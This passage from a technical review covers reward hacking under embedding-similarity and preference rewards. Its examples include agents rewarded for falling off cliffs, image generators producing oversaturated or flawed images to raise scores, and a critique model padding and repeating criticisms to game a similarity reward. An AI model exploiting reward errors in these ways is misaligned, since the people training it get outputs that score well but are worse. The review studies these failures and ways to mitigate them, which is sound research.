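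Neither explanation fully applies to the map editor. Baek and colleagues' reward compares maps with maps, so it cannot have a mismatch between text and images. They trained the encoder on maps, so domain shift should mainly affect the half-finished maps mentioned earlier. Non-linearity affects how the agent trades style against monsters, but it doesn't cause the reward to rank the less human-looking of two maps higher.

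Fu and colleagues' repair would also be hard to apply to style. It needs a task reward that recognises success, and the designer has one for the number of monsters but not for whether a map looks human-made. The designer could instead treat human-made maps as successes and the agent's own maps as failures. Baek and colleagues' encoder learned from a similar contrast but is frozen, whereas Fu and colleagues' heads keep learning from the agent's latest failures.

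### Similar to the instruction, but wrong

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied these errors in games where the agent follows a list of instructions. They distinguish false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, from false negatives, where the agent fulfils it and gets no reward. They describe two ways cosine similarity produces false positives.

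One problem, called state entanglement, occurs when the similarity depends more on shared words than on what happens in the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close, but they lead to very different states. The other problem, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high reward for only picking up the tool. An agent told to turn off the machinery and then do maintenance may earn a high reward even if it does the maintenance first, which could be dangerous.

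To test for these errors, Huang and colleagues took recorded episodes with matching instructions and altered them so they no longer matched. They played the images backwards, or changed "do" to "do not do" in the instruction. They also joined two episodes and their instructions, then swapped the two halves of either the images or the text, or removed one half. None of these altered pairs shows an agent following its instruction, so their scores should be low. In all three games, the models gave many of them high scores.

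Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on expert play, with about 80,000 pairs for each of two games and about 300 for the third, and had included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches. On test pairs from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, about 98% of the rewards one model gave were correct. Even so, agents trained on these rewards did much worse in Crafter than agents with no similarity reward.

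The likely reason is that the test pairs came from experts, while a learning agent reaches many states that no expert visits. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key and leave the room, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. A model's accuracy on recorded examples is therefore a poor guide to how often it will be wrong once an agent's actions determine its inputs. For the same reason, the 98% matching accuracy that Baek and colleagues report for their encoder is not enough to evaluate it.

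### What a joint embedding can represent

Order, completeness and negation matter for similarity rewards because hard constraints often depend on them. A designer might ask for no bats near the entrance, or for a key that the player can reach before the door. A better encoder that could represent these conditions might eliminate the false positives, though some may come from how joint embeddings work.

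*ReCLIP* (2022) was an early test of how well CLIP handles spatial relations. It used computer-generated scenes of simple objects and had CLIP choose between two phrases or two images that differed in a relation such as "left" or "behind". CLIP did well on control questions without spatial relations, but its accuracy on the spatial ones was close to the 50% of random guessing. The test covered one early model, and better training might have fixed the problem.

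*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) concludes that even perfect encoders, which could put every image and text at the best possible point in the space, cannot meet all the requirements of an ideal arrangement. A picture must be closer to its own description than to another one. Pictures that pair the same objects and attributes differently, such as a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere, must not have parallel vectors. Pictures with the same objects in different positions must have different embeddings, and the space must also represent negation correctly. If this conclusion is right, more data and larger encoders will not remove every such error as long as the score is a plain cosine between two vectors.

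An encoder that represents a sentence by adding up one vector for each word does not preserve which words go together. "Few bats and many walls" gets exactly the same embedding as "many bats and few walls", because the order of addition makes no difference. Real encoders are less crude, but contrastive training often allows something similar, as in the "bag-of-words" behaviour that Lubana and colleagues describe.

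Counting is slightly different, because geometry alone does not prevent a similarity reward from being highest at the correct count. An encoder could place maps with 0 to 256 bats in order along half a circle. A map with 20 bats would then best match a reference with 20. But each extra bat would turn the vector by only 0.7 degrees, so going from 19 bats to 20 would raise the cosine by 0.00008. Even multiplied by 30, the factor Baek and colleagues use, this increase would give the agent about 0.002, compared with 1 from the constraint reward.

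The encoder could avoid this weak signal by giving every count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. But then a map with 21 bats would be just as far from the goal as one with 200, so the reward would not guide the agent toward the goal. A high-dimensional space allows compromises between these arrangements, but contrastive training does not push the encoder toward them unless its examples differ by exactly one bat.

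Baek and colleagues' encoder has an advantage over CLIP for positions because it also receives the coordinates of each cell, which should help it tell bats in the west from bats in the east. It compares maps with maps, so it doesn't need to match a negated sentence to an image when it computes the reward. The limits on pairing and negation matter more when the reference is a text.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

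Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding the wrong behaviour does more harm than failing to reward the right behaviour. To test this without an unreliable encoder, they wrote simulated reward models that read the agent's true position from *Montezuma's Revenge*. One version withheld a share of the correct rewards. Another gave every correct reward but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering the same share of the map. Agents performed worse with the added rewards than with the missing ones.

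A more detailed experiment covered three rooms of the game. Most of the agents also received a novelty bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score in the table is the area under the training curve, which is higher when an agent succeeds earlier:

| Rewards in addition to the game's own | Agents that reached the exit | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | All failed |
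| Perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty bonus and perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty bonus and small rewards near the targets | 73% | 0.183 |
| Novelty bonus and instruction rewards in any order | 17% | 0.051 |

The agents in the last row could collect rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones. Many kept pursuing the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, so the best policy had not changed, but the agents settled on a worse policy before finding it, as the robot arm did beside the closed door.

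Huang and colleagues treat the novelty bonus alone as the extreme case of false negatives, since it includes no instruction rewards. It easily beat both faulty reward models. Without the bonus, however, all agents failed when they received no instruction rewards, and all succeeded when the instruction reward was perfect. So false negatives can cause complete failure when the agent has no other way to explore. The experiment doesn't test false positives without the bonus, so it doesn't show which error is worse in that case. Its results also come from one game, which Huang and colleagues chose because it is hard.

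The perfect reward also had a drawback, since following an expert's route can keep an agent from finding a better one. Agents with only the novelty bonus found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope instead of using the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions.

### The theoretical argument

Huang and colleagues first explain why instruction rewards should help. A sparse reward gives training almost no guidance, so they model training as a random walk through the policy's possible settings. The time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance, so covering a distance of 10 takes about 100 steps, while covering ten separate distances of 1 takes about 10 steps in total. Rewards for intermediate goals can therefore speed up learning if the goals divide the route without making it much longer.

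They then treat the reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of $V^*(s)$, the best discounted return that an agent can still earn from state $s$. If the only reward is 1 at a goal 20 steps away and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $V^*(s) = 0.99^{20} = 0.82$. If a model wrongly classifies an instruction as completed, it might place the goal only 5 steps away, which gives $h(s) = 0.99^5 = 0.95$. In these terms, a false positive is an overestimate of $V^*(s)$ and a false negative is an underestimate.

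The argument uses a framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. The agent receives part of the estimate $h$ as an extra reward, and a coefficient $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls how much it relies on it. The shortfall from the best possible return then has two parts. One comes from the agent's imperfect learning. The other, called the bias, comes from the extra reward itself and satisfies

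$$\text{bias} \le (1-\beta)\,\gamma\,(B_1 + B_2)$$

Here $B_1$ adds up the underestimates $V^*(s) - h(s)$ along the best policy's path. $B_2$ adds up $h(s) - \tilde V^*(s)$ along the agent's own path, where $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value with the extra reward included. Both sums are discounted expectations.

An estimate is pessimistic if looking one step ahead never lowers it. Then $B_2$ cannot be positive, so only $B_1$ matters. As long as the estimates are not negative, $B_1$ is largest when they are all zero, which is the same as giving no hints. Missing rewards can therefore remove the benefit of the hints, but they can't raise this bound above its value without hints.

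A single overestimate is enough to break the condition. In the example, the best next state is 19 steps from the goal, so looking ahead gives at most 0.82, well below the estimated 0.95. $B_2$ can then be positive. Because it is measured along the agent's path, it can grow as the agent learns to seek out overrated states, and Huang and colleagues give no simple limit on its size.

This explains quite well why the two errors might differ. An underestimate matters mainly on the best route, while an overestimate can matter anywhere the agent might go. It does not prove that false positives are always worse, because a higher upper bound on the loss does not show that a larger loss occurs. The argument also assumes that definite states mark the completion of each instruction, which is reasonable for grabbing a key but less so for "looks human-made".

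The construction also has a gap, because the appendix defines $h$ as the true value $V^*$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so $h$ can never be too high. The argument can allow false positives only by relying on the looser description, in which the model misjudges the number of steps left.

### Rewarding less often

BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), the remedy Huang and colleagues propose, makes the reward more conservative in several ways. One is to replace the continuous similarity score with a yes-or-no decision based on a threshold. To choose the threshold, they compute similarity scores for correct pairs of episodes and instructions and aim for a value that at least 90% of those pairs pass.

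When the agent passes the threshold, it receives the reward once, and the system moves on to the next instruction. In the original versions, the agent could collect similarity rewards for one instruction until they added up to 2, so it could complete the instruction through many small false positives.

BiMI also reduces rewards that appear too often. If $s_k$ is the similarity for instruction $k$ and $\hat q$ is the threshold, the reward is

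$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s_k \ge \hat q] - p_k,\; 0\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The number $p_k$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model detected the instruction as fulfilled. If it detected "climb the ladder" in 40% of steps, many of those detections were probably wrong, and the next detection gives a reward of only 0.6.

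The calibration mainly protects against false negatives, because it concerns how many correct pairs pass. It does not limit how many wrong states will pass once the agent starts exploring. Giving the reward only once and discounting it for frequency have to limit the damage from these false positives.

Huang and colleagues tested BiMI in Crafter, *Montezuma's Revenge* and Minigrid, where the agent moves through rooms and touches objects in a given order. The scores below combine success rates on individual subtasks. They come from a reward model that looks only at the latest image:

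| Rewards | Minigrid | Montezuma | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward only | 24.9 | 0.151 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 55.5 | 0.174 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with threshold and single payment | 31.2 | 0.137 | 10.7 |
| Full BiMI | 37.5 | 0.162 | 8.0 |
| Full BiMI and novelty bonus | 57.7 | 0.267 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled the score of the similarity reward, mostly by using a threshold and giving the reward only once. But the novelty bonus alone scored higher than BiMI, and adding BiMI to it raised the score only from 55.5 to 57.7. Theclearest benefit was in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the combination scored 0.267, well above either part alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that BiMI's rare but more reliable rewards mark important places, while the novelty bonus helps the agent explore between them. A second reward model, which accounts for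 changes over time, gave similar results in both games.

In Crafter, the frequency discount hurt performance. The player must drink water repeatedly to survive, so a reward that appears often can be correct. The fixed list of instructions also suited the game poorly because zombies may attack at any moment. With or without BiMI, every agent that followed instructions scored below one trained only on the game's own reward. The frequency discount could cause a similar problem for a map editor, because a good agent should produce maps that look human-made most of the time.

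### A stricter generative judge

The same caution can help with generative vision-language models. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm partly on imagined attempts, which a world model generated as videos. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, judged whether each imagined attempt had succeeded, and the robot learned only from those that passed.

When the judge answered only yes or no, it accepted too many attempts. Of 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, it accepted 23, and 8 of those were failures, so about a third of the robot's supposed successes would have been bad examples. Guo and colleagues instead accepted an attempt only if the probability that the judge assigned to the word "yes" was above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives.

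A stricter threshold also rejects some real successes, and the judge had already missed 7 of 22. That matters less here because the world model can easily produce hundreds more attempts. The robot's average success rate on five tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when it was trained only on successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a robot with the looser threshold, so we don't know how much the stricter one contributed to this result.

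They found that the world model also predicted success too often. When trained only on expert demonstrations, it wrongly showed success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20, but increased missed successes from 2 to 4 of 30. Fu and colleagues similarly train their projection heads on failed episodes. Huang and colleagues created mismatches for their models from expert play, which contains few of the mistakes that a learning agent makes.

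## What happens when similarity rewards are optimised hard

A reward that wrongly accepts one output in a thousand does little harm if the agent rarely produces that output. But training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the reward wrongly accepts. The damage therefore depends on how far training goes as well as how often the reward is wrong. The best evidence comes from image generation, where researchers have trained models on similarity scores for thousands of steps while tracking other measures of quality.

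### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues turned the idea of reward hacking into a precise condition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

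Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Hardly any proxy passes this test. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose its actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose, for example, that three map-editing policies have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy ranks them correctly but gives them 0, 0.8 and 1. An agent could follow the best policy in 65% of episodes and the worst in the rest. This mixture scores 0.65 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks it below the middle policy even though its true value is higher. A safe proxy would have to get the relative sizes of the differences right as well as the order. Considering only near-optimal policies does not help.

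For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but a small change in the true reward can make them hackable. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that counts each room as 1 is then unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner now prefers the clean kitchen.

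A reward based on cosine similarity to a few human-made maps will almost certainly be hackable in this sense. But the definition only requires that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They cite earlier experiments in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

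*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy had. In a traffic example, average speed correlated well with short commutes, but a policy optimised for speed did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. For the map editor, a natural base policy would be an agent trained on the constraint reward alone.

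### How a small average error becomes a large one

The simplest case comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose the proxy is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with a proxy score of $x$, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = x] = x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

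If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true quality, the fraction is 0.8, so outputs with a score of 3 are worth 2.4 on average. The noise averages zero over all outputs but 0.6 among these, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors. True quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score but can't make further optimisation harmful.

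Rare, large errors can. Suppose a reward is exactly right for 999 maps in every 1,000, whose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining map has an odd tile pattern and gets a reward of 10, although its quality is only 0. The average error is 0.01. Now draw some maps at random and keep the one with the highest reward:

| Maps drawn | Chance of keeping an odd map | Average reward | Average true quality |
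|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.52 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Moderate selection works very well here, but heavy selection eliminates the entire gain while the reward keeps rising. Testing the reward on 100 random maps would most likely reveal no error.

Reinforcement learning can go further than drawing samples because it changes the policy step by step. It can reach outputs that the original policy would practically never have produced, and the reward's errors may be much more common there. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better keeps rewarding length beyond the point where length helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which strong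 optimisation moves outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

### A scaling law for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, as in the table above.

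They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the benefit of optimising the proxy and $\beta$ the damage from its errors, and both coefficients differ between the two methods. With best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

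Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. However, they settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. A KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, had roughly the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

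The formula also gives a reason to update the reward during training. If the designer splits the optimisation into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted final score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, and the researchers did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

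Neither study used embedding similarity, so their coefficients cannot be used to predict when a CLIP reward will fail. But if similarity rewards follow a curve of this general shape, early success is weak evidence of safety. Baumli and colleagues, for example, saw no reward hacking within their training budget, but they may have stopped before the peak.

### Image generators trained on preference scores

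Many rewards for image generation, such as HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore, are CLIP models that researchers have tuned on people's choices between images. Aesthetic Score is a small network that rates images from their CLIP features.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on plain CLIP similarity alone and tracked two preference scores, HPS and HP:

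| Training steps | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

The first 3.4% of CLIP improvement came with almost no loss in HP. Over the last 100 steps, CLIP gained only 0.7 points while HP fell by more than 3. This is compatible with the studies mentioned earlier that improved image generators by training them on CLIP, since a researcher who stopped at step 200 would have reported a success. HPS and HP are also proxies, but they predicted people's choices with 73% and 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for CLIP.

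Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different kinds of reward. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps on each of the following:

- HPS, as a measure of what people like.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
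- HPS and the object detector together.

Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the measures of compositional correctness and agreement with the prompt. Under HPS, the metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward but lowered preference and aesthetic scores. Three other measures, including PickScore, did not improve consistently under any of the rewards. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

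The images also changed in ways that matched the rewards. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours, even when combined with the detector. The detector and ORM led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards produced structural flaws such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward prevented these flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one visibly flawed, and checked which image each reward scored higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half:

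| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS, ORM and the detector had similar accuracies for different reasons. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so they put little pressure on the generator in either direction. HPS always scored the two images differently, but its rankings were hardly more accurate than chance. Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image the higher score more often than chance would explain ($p \approx 0.02$), so training on it could encourage flaws.

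Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a vision-language model to say whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. Those images were of the same kind as the test pairs, so the 0.80 may be somewhat inflated.

They then tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, with most of the weight on consistency. They also repeated the training with a 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro:

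| Reward in training | Score, 1B model | Score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.516 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.380 | 0.488 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.401 | 0.523 |

These results do not show damage in every case, since the small model improved under every reward. Its consistency score rose after HPS training even though the alignment measures had fallen during that training, so two ways of measuring agreement with the prompt moved in opposite directions. For the large model, HPS training raised aesthetics from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and the total fell below that of the untrained model. If WISE represents the true goal, the large model's result is reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, while the small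 model's result under the same reward is not. A plausible reason is that the large model was already good, so HPS training had fewer real faults to correct.

Combining rewards helped both models. For the large model, adding the detector to HPS raised the total more than adding ArtifactReward did, but ArtifactReward raised realism far more, to 0.66. Hong and colleagues still found saturated colours and distorted objects in images from the model trained with HPS and the detector. A combination can only correct errors that at least one of its rewards detects, and neither HPS nor the detector reliably detects a duplicated limb.

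The training algorithm can amplify small errors in the reward. GRPO, a common method for image generators, produces a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A group of two images with rewards of 0.300 and 0.301 therefore gets the same training signal as a group with 0.2 and 0.4. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that this can magnify negligible differences, which is a particular concern for cosines because they often lie in a narrow range. They also point out that maximising reward alone favours a policy that always produces its single highest-scoring image, even if the reward contains no errors.

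### Exact-looking checks can fail too

The detector in Hong and colleagues' experiment resembles a constraint reward, since it checks for specific objects. It still led to worse-looking images, partly because it ignores everything it doesn't check and partly because it relies on a neural network to recognise the objects, which odd patterns can fool. A monster count in a tile map also ignores everything it doesn't check, so the bats can still end up in an ugly clump. But the program reads the tiles directly, so no odd pattern can make it count nineteen bats as twenty.

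A similarity reward can help with that weakness. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to render legible text. Their exact-looking reward came from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image. Training on this reward alone raised reading accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but human raters found the images less attractive than before. The researchers then used a weighted sum:

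$$R = \lambda\, R_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)\cos\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $f$ is CLIP's image encoder, $x$ is the generated image, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a good reference image for the same prompt. Accuracy stayed at 0.91, and raters preferred the aesthetics of the new images to those of images from OCR training alone in 85.3% of comparisons.

This setup combines an exact reward with a similarity reward, as in the map designer's case, and the similarity reward did not measurably lower the exact one. Making an image attractive while keeping its text legible is presumably easy, so the best images for the two rewards may be close together, which would make the earlier $\Delta$ small.

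### Updating the reward during training

Mao and colleagues also tested whether a similarity reward holds up better if it changes along with the generator. They used DINO, a vision model trained on images without captions. In the fixed version, the reward was the cosine between the DINO embeddings of the generated image and a reference image. In the adversarial version, DINO stayed frozen, but a small classifier on top of it was continually trained to distinguish reference images from the generator's latest outputs. The generator earned reward for images that the classifier classified as references, and those misclassified images then became new negative examples for training the classifier.

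Experts compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the adversarial version in 66.3% of comparisons for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. This result and the scaling law's prediction both support updating the reward. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating, because the adversarial reward also uses individual patches in addition to the whole image and replaces cosine similarity with a learned classifier. Testing a classifier that was trained once and then frozen would have separated the effect of updating from the effects of these other changes.

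The same idea improved training with PickScore as the reward. Mao and colleagues updated the reward model only when generated images began to score higher on average than the reference images, which they treat as a warning of reward hacking. The final PickScore was almost the same with updates (22.78) as without (22.82), yet raters preferred the quality of the updated version's images 70% of the time, a difference that PickScore did not reflect. A KL penalty was less useful in this experiment because it held PickScore at 21.84, barely above the untrained model's 21.70.

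Baek and colleagues could use the same warning sign with their frozen encoder. They could measure the average cosine similarity between human maps for the same instruction, then check whether the agent's maps score clearly higher against those human maps. A higher score might mean that the agent has found a harmless compromise between styles or exploited an error, so someone should look at the maps.

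The quality of an updated reward is limited by the quality of its references. Mao and colleagues used references from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so their classifier learned to recognise that model's output rather than human work. Wang and colleagues add in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can end up with the same blind spots if they adapt to each other without outside data.

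### Replacing one score with explicit criteria

Newer preference rewards use generative vision-language models instead of CLIP, but they can fail in the same way. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on HPSv3, a reward of this newer type. One prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. The researchers had noticed that such rewards often give higher scores to images with people, bright light and sharp detail.

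HPSv3 training had mixed effects on two benchmarks that test how well images follow their prompts. On short prompts, it lowered the UniGenBench++ score from 61.0 to 58.8 but raised the TIIF score from 65.3 to 68.8. The chef's hat example shows that an image can score highly and still break a requirement, but the mixed results don't support a general claim that HPSv3 training makes prompt-following worse.

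AutoRubric-T2I replaces the single score with a list of written criteria. A vision-language model examines 256 pairs of images with known human preferences and proposes rules that would explain the choices. A statistical procedure then keeps the most predictive rules and gives each a positive weight. For a new image, the reward is

$$R = \sum_j w_j\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image meets criterion $j$. Training on this reward raised the two benchmark scores to 62.7 and 71.6. In a human study with 20 prompts, people chose its images 44.8% of the time from four options, where chance would give 25%.

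HPSv3 predicted 74.0% of preferences correctly on its own test set, compared with 63.9% for the rubric with the model used in training. On a benchmark from outside that data, the rubric led 62.5% to 59.4%. The second comparison better predicted which reward would train the better generator, probably because training also moves a generator away from familiar images.

The separate criteria make failures easier to find, since a designer can see that an image scored well on lighting but badly on the requested objects. But the reward is still a weighted sum, so the generator can break a rule such as "the number of objects matches the prompt" and make up the lost reward on other criteria.

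### Similarity between texts

Text rewards can measure similarity with embeddings or with a language model's judgement, and the two methods have different weaknesses. In 2022, Cho and colleagues trained an image-captioning model using the CLIP similarity between image and caption as the reward. The captions became ungrammatical, and the researchers fixed this by adding a reward for grammar. This fits CLIP's tendency to treat text as a "bag of words", so that a string of the right words can match an image about as well as a proper sentence.

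DDPO, a 2023 method for training image generators, used embeddings less directly. As Hong and colleagues describe it, a vision-language model captions the generated image, and BERTScore compares word embeddings to measure how similar the caption is in meaning to the prompt. The generator can then earn reward for an image that the captioning model describes wrongly. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

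In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers and explain which is better. The model often picked the right answer for poor reasons, so they also rewarded it when its criticisms resembled those of a human reviewer. They measured similarity with a language model, GPT-5 mini, which extracted the points from both texts and matched them.

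The researchers first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. This measure did not penalise extra points, and the model learned to produce far too many. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. They then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for the share of the model's points that match the human's. Late in a long training run, the model began to repeat the same criticism, and the similarity reward rose again while the model picked the better answer less often.

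Before training, recall over all of the human's points was the most accurate method tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it identified sound criticisms with 94% accuracy on 49 hand-labelled examples. But those examples came from a model that had not yet been trained on the reward, so they contained few of the padded lists that recall later encouraged.

A language-model judge is easier to fix than an embedding. Wang and colleagues added an instruction for the judge to check for repeated arguments first, whereas an embedding with the same fault would have to be retrained on new data. But they could write that instruction only after seeing the model repeat itself.

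## What a weighting coefficient can and cannot do

Adding a second reward limited the damage in several of these experiments, but someone has to choose its weight. The weight has to make the rewards comparable in size and also express which matters more. It can match the sizes fairly well, at least for one task at a time. But there may be no weight that selects the output a designer wants, and training may not follow the priority that the weight is meant to express.

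### Scale and priority

Baek and colleagues write their similarity weight as $30\lambda$, which separates the two jobs. The 30 makes up for the cosine changing by hundredths while a monster count changes by whole monsters, and $\lambda$ sets the priority. However, a factor that suits one task may not suit another. Suppose the agent raises the cosine by 0.3 over an episode, which earns 9 at $\lambda = 1$. The constraint reward adds up to the error that the agent removes, and this depends on the units of the task. With some made-up errors:

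| Task | Error removed | Similarity's share of the total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bats | 65 | 12% |
| Path length | 20 | 31% |
| Number of regions | 3 | 75% |

A designer who tuned $\lambda$ on bats and reused it for regions would unintentionally change the priority of the constraint relative to similarity. Dividing each constraint reward by the error of the starting map, as the progress measure does, would put the tasks on a common scale. But the similarity gained by giving up a monster varies with the current map and the references even within one task, as the monster example showed.

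A weight works best when one unit of a reward always has the same value. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the prices per kilo. No market determines how much cosine similarity a monster is worth, and the designer may not value every monster equally. For example, the first missing monster might break a quest, while the second does no further harm.

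### A map that no weighting selects

Suppose an agent can make three maps. Control measures how closely a map meets the numerical request, and similarity measures how human-made it looks. The total is $a \cdot \text{control} + (1-a) \cdot \text{similarity}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1:

| Map | Control | Similarity | Total at $a = 0.4$ | Total at $a = 0.54$ | Total at $a = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
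| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.480 | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.560 |
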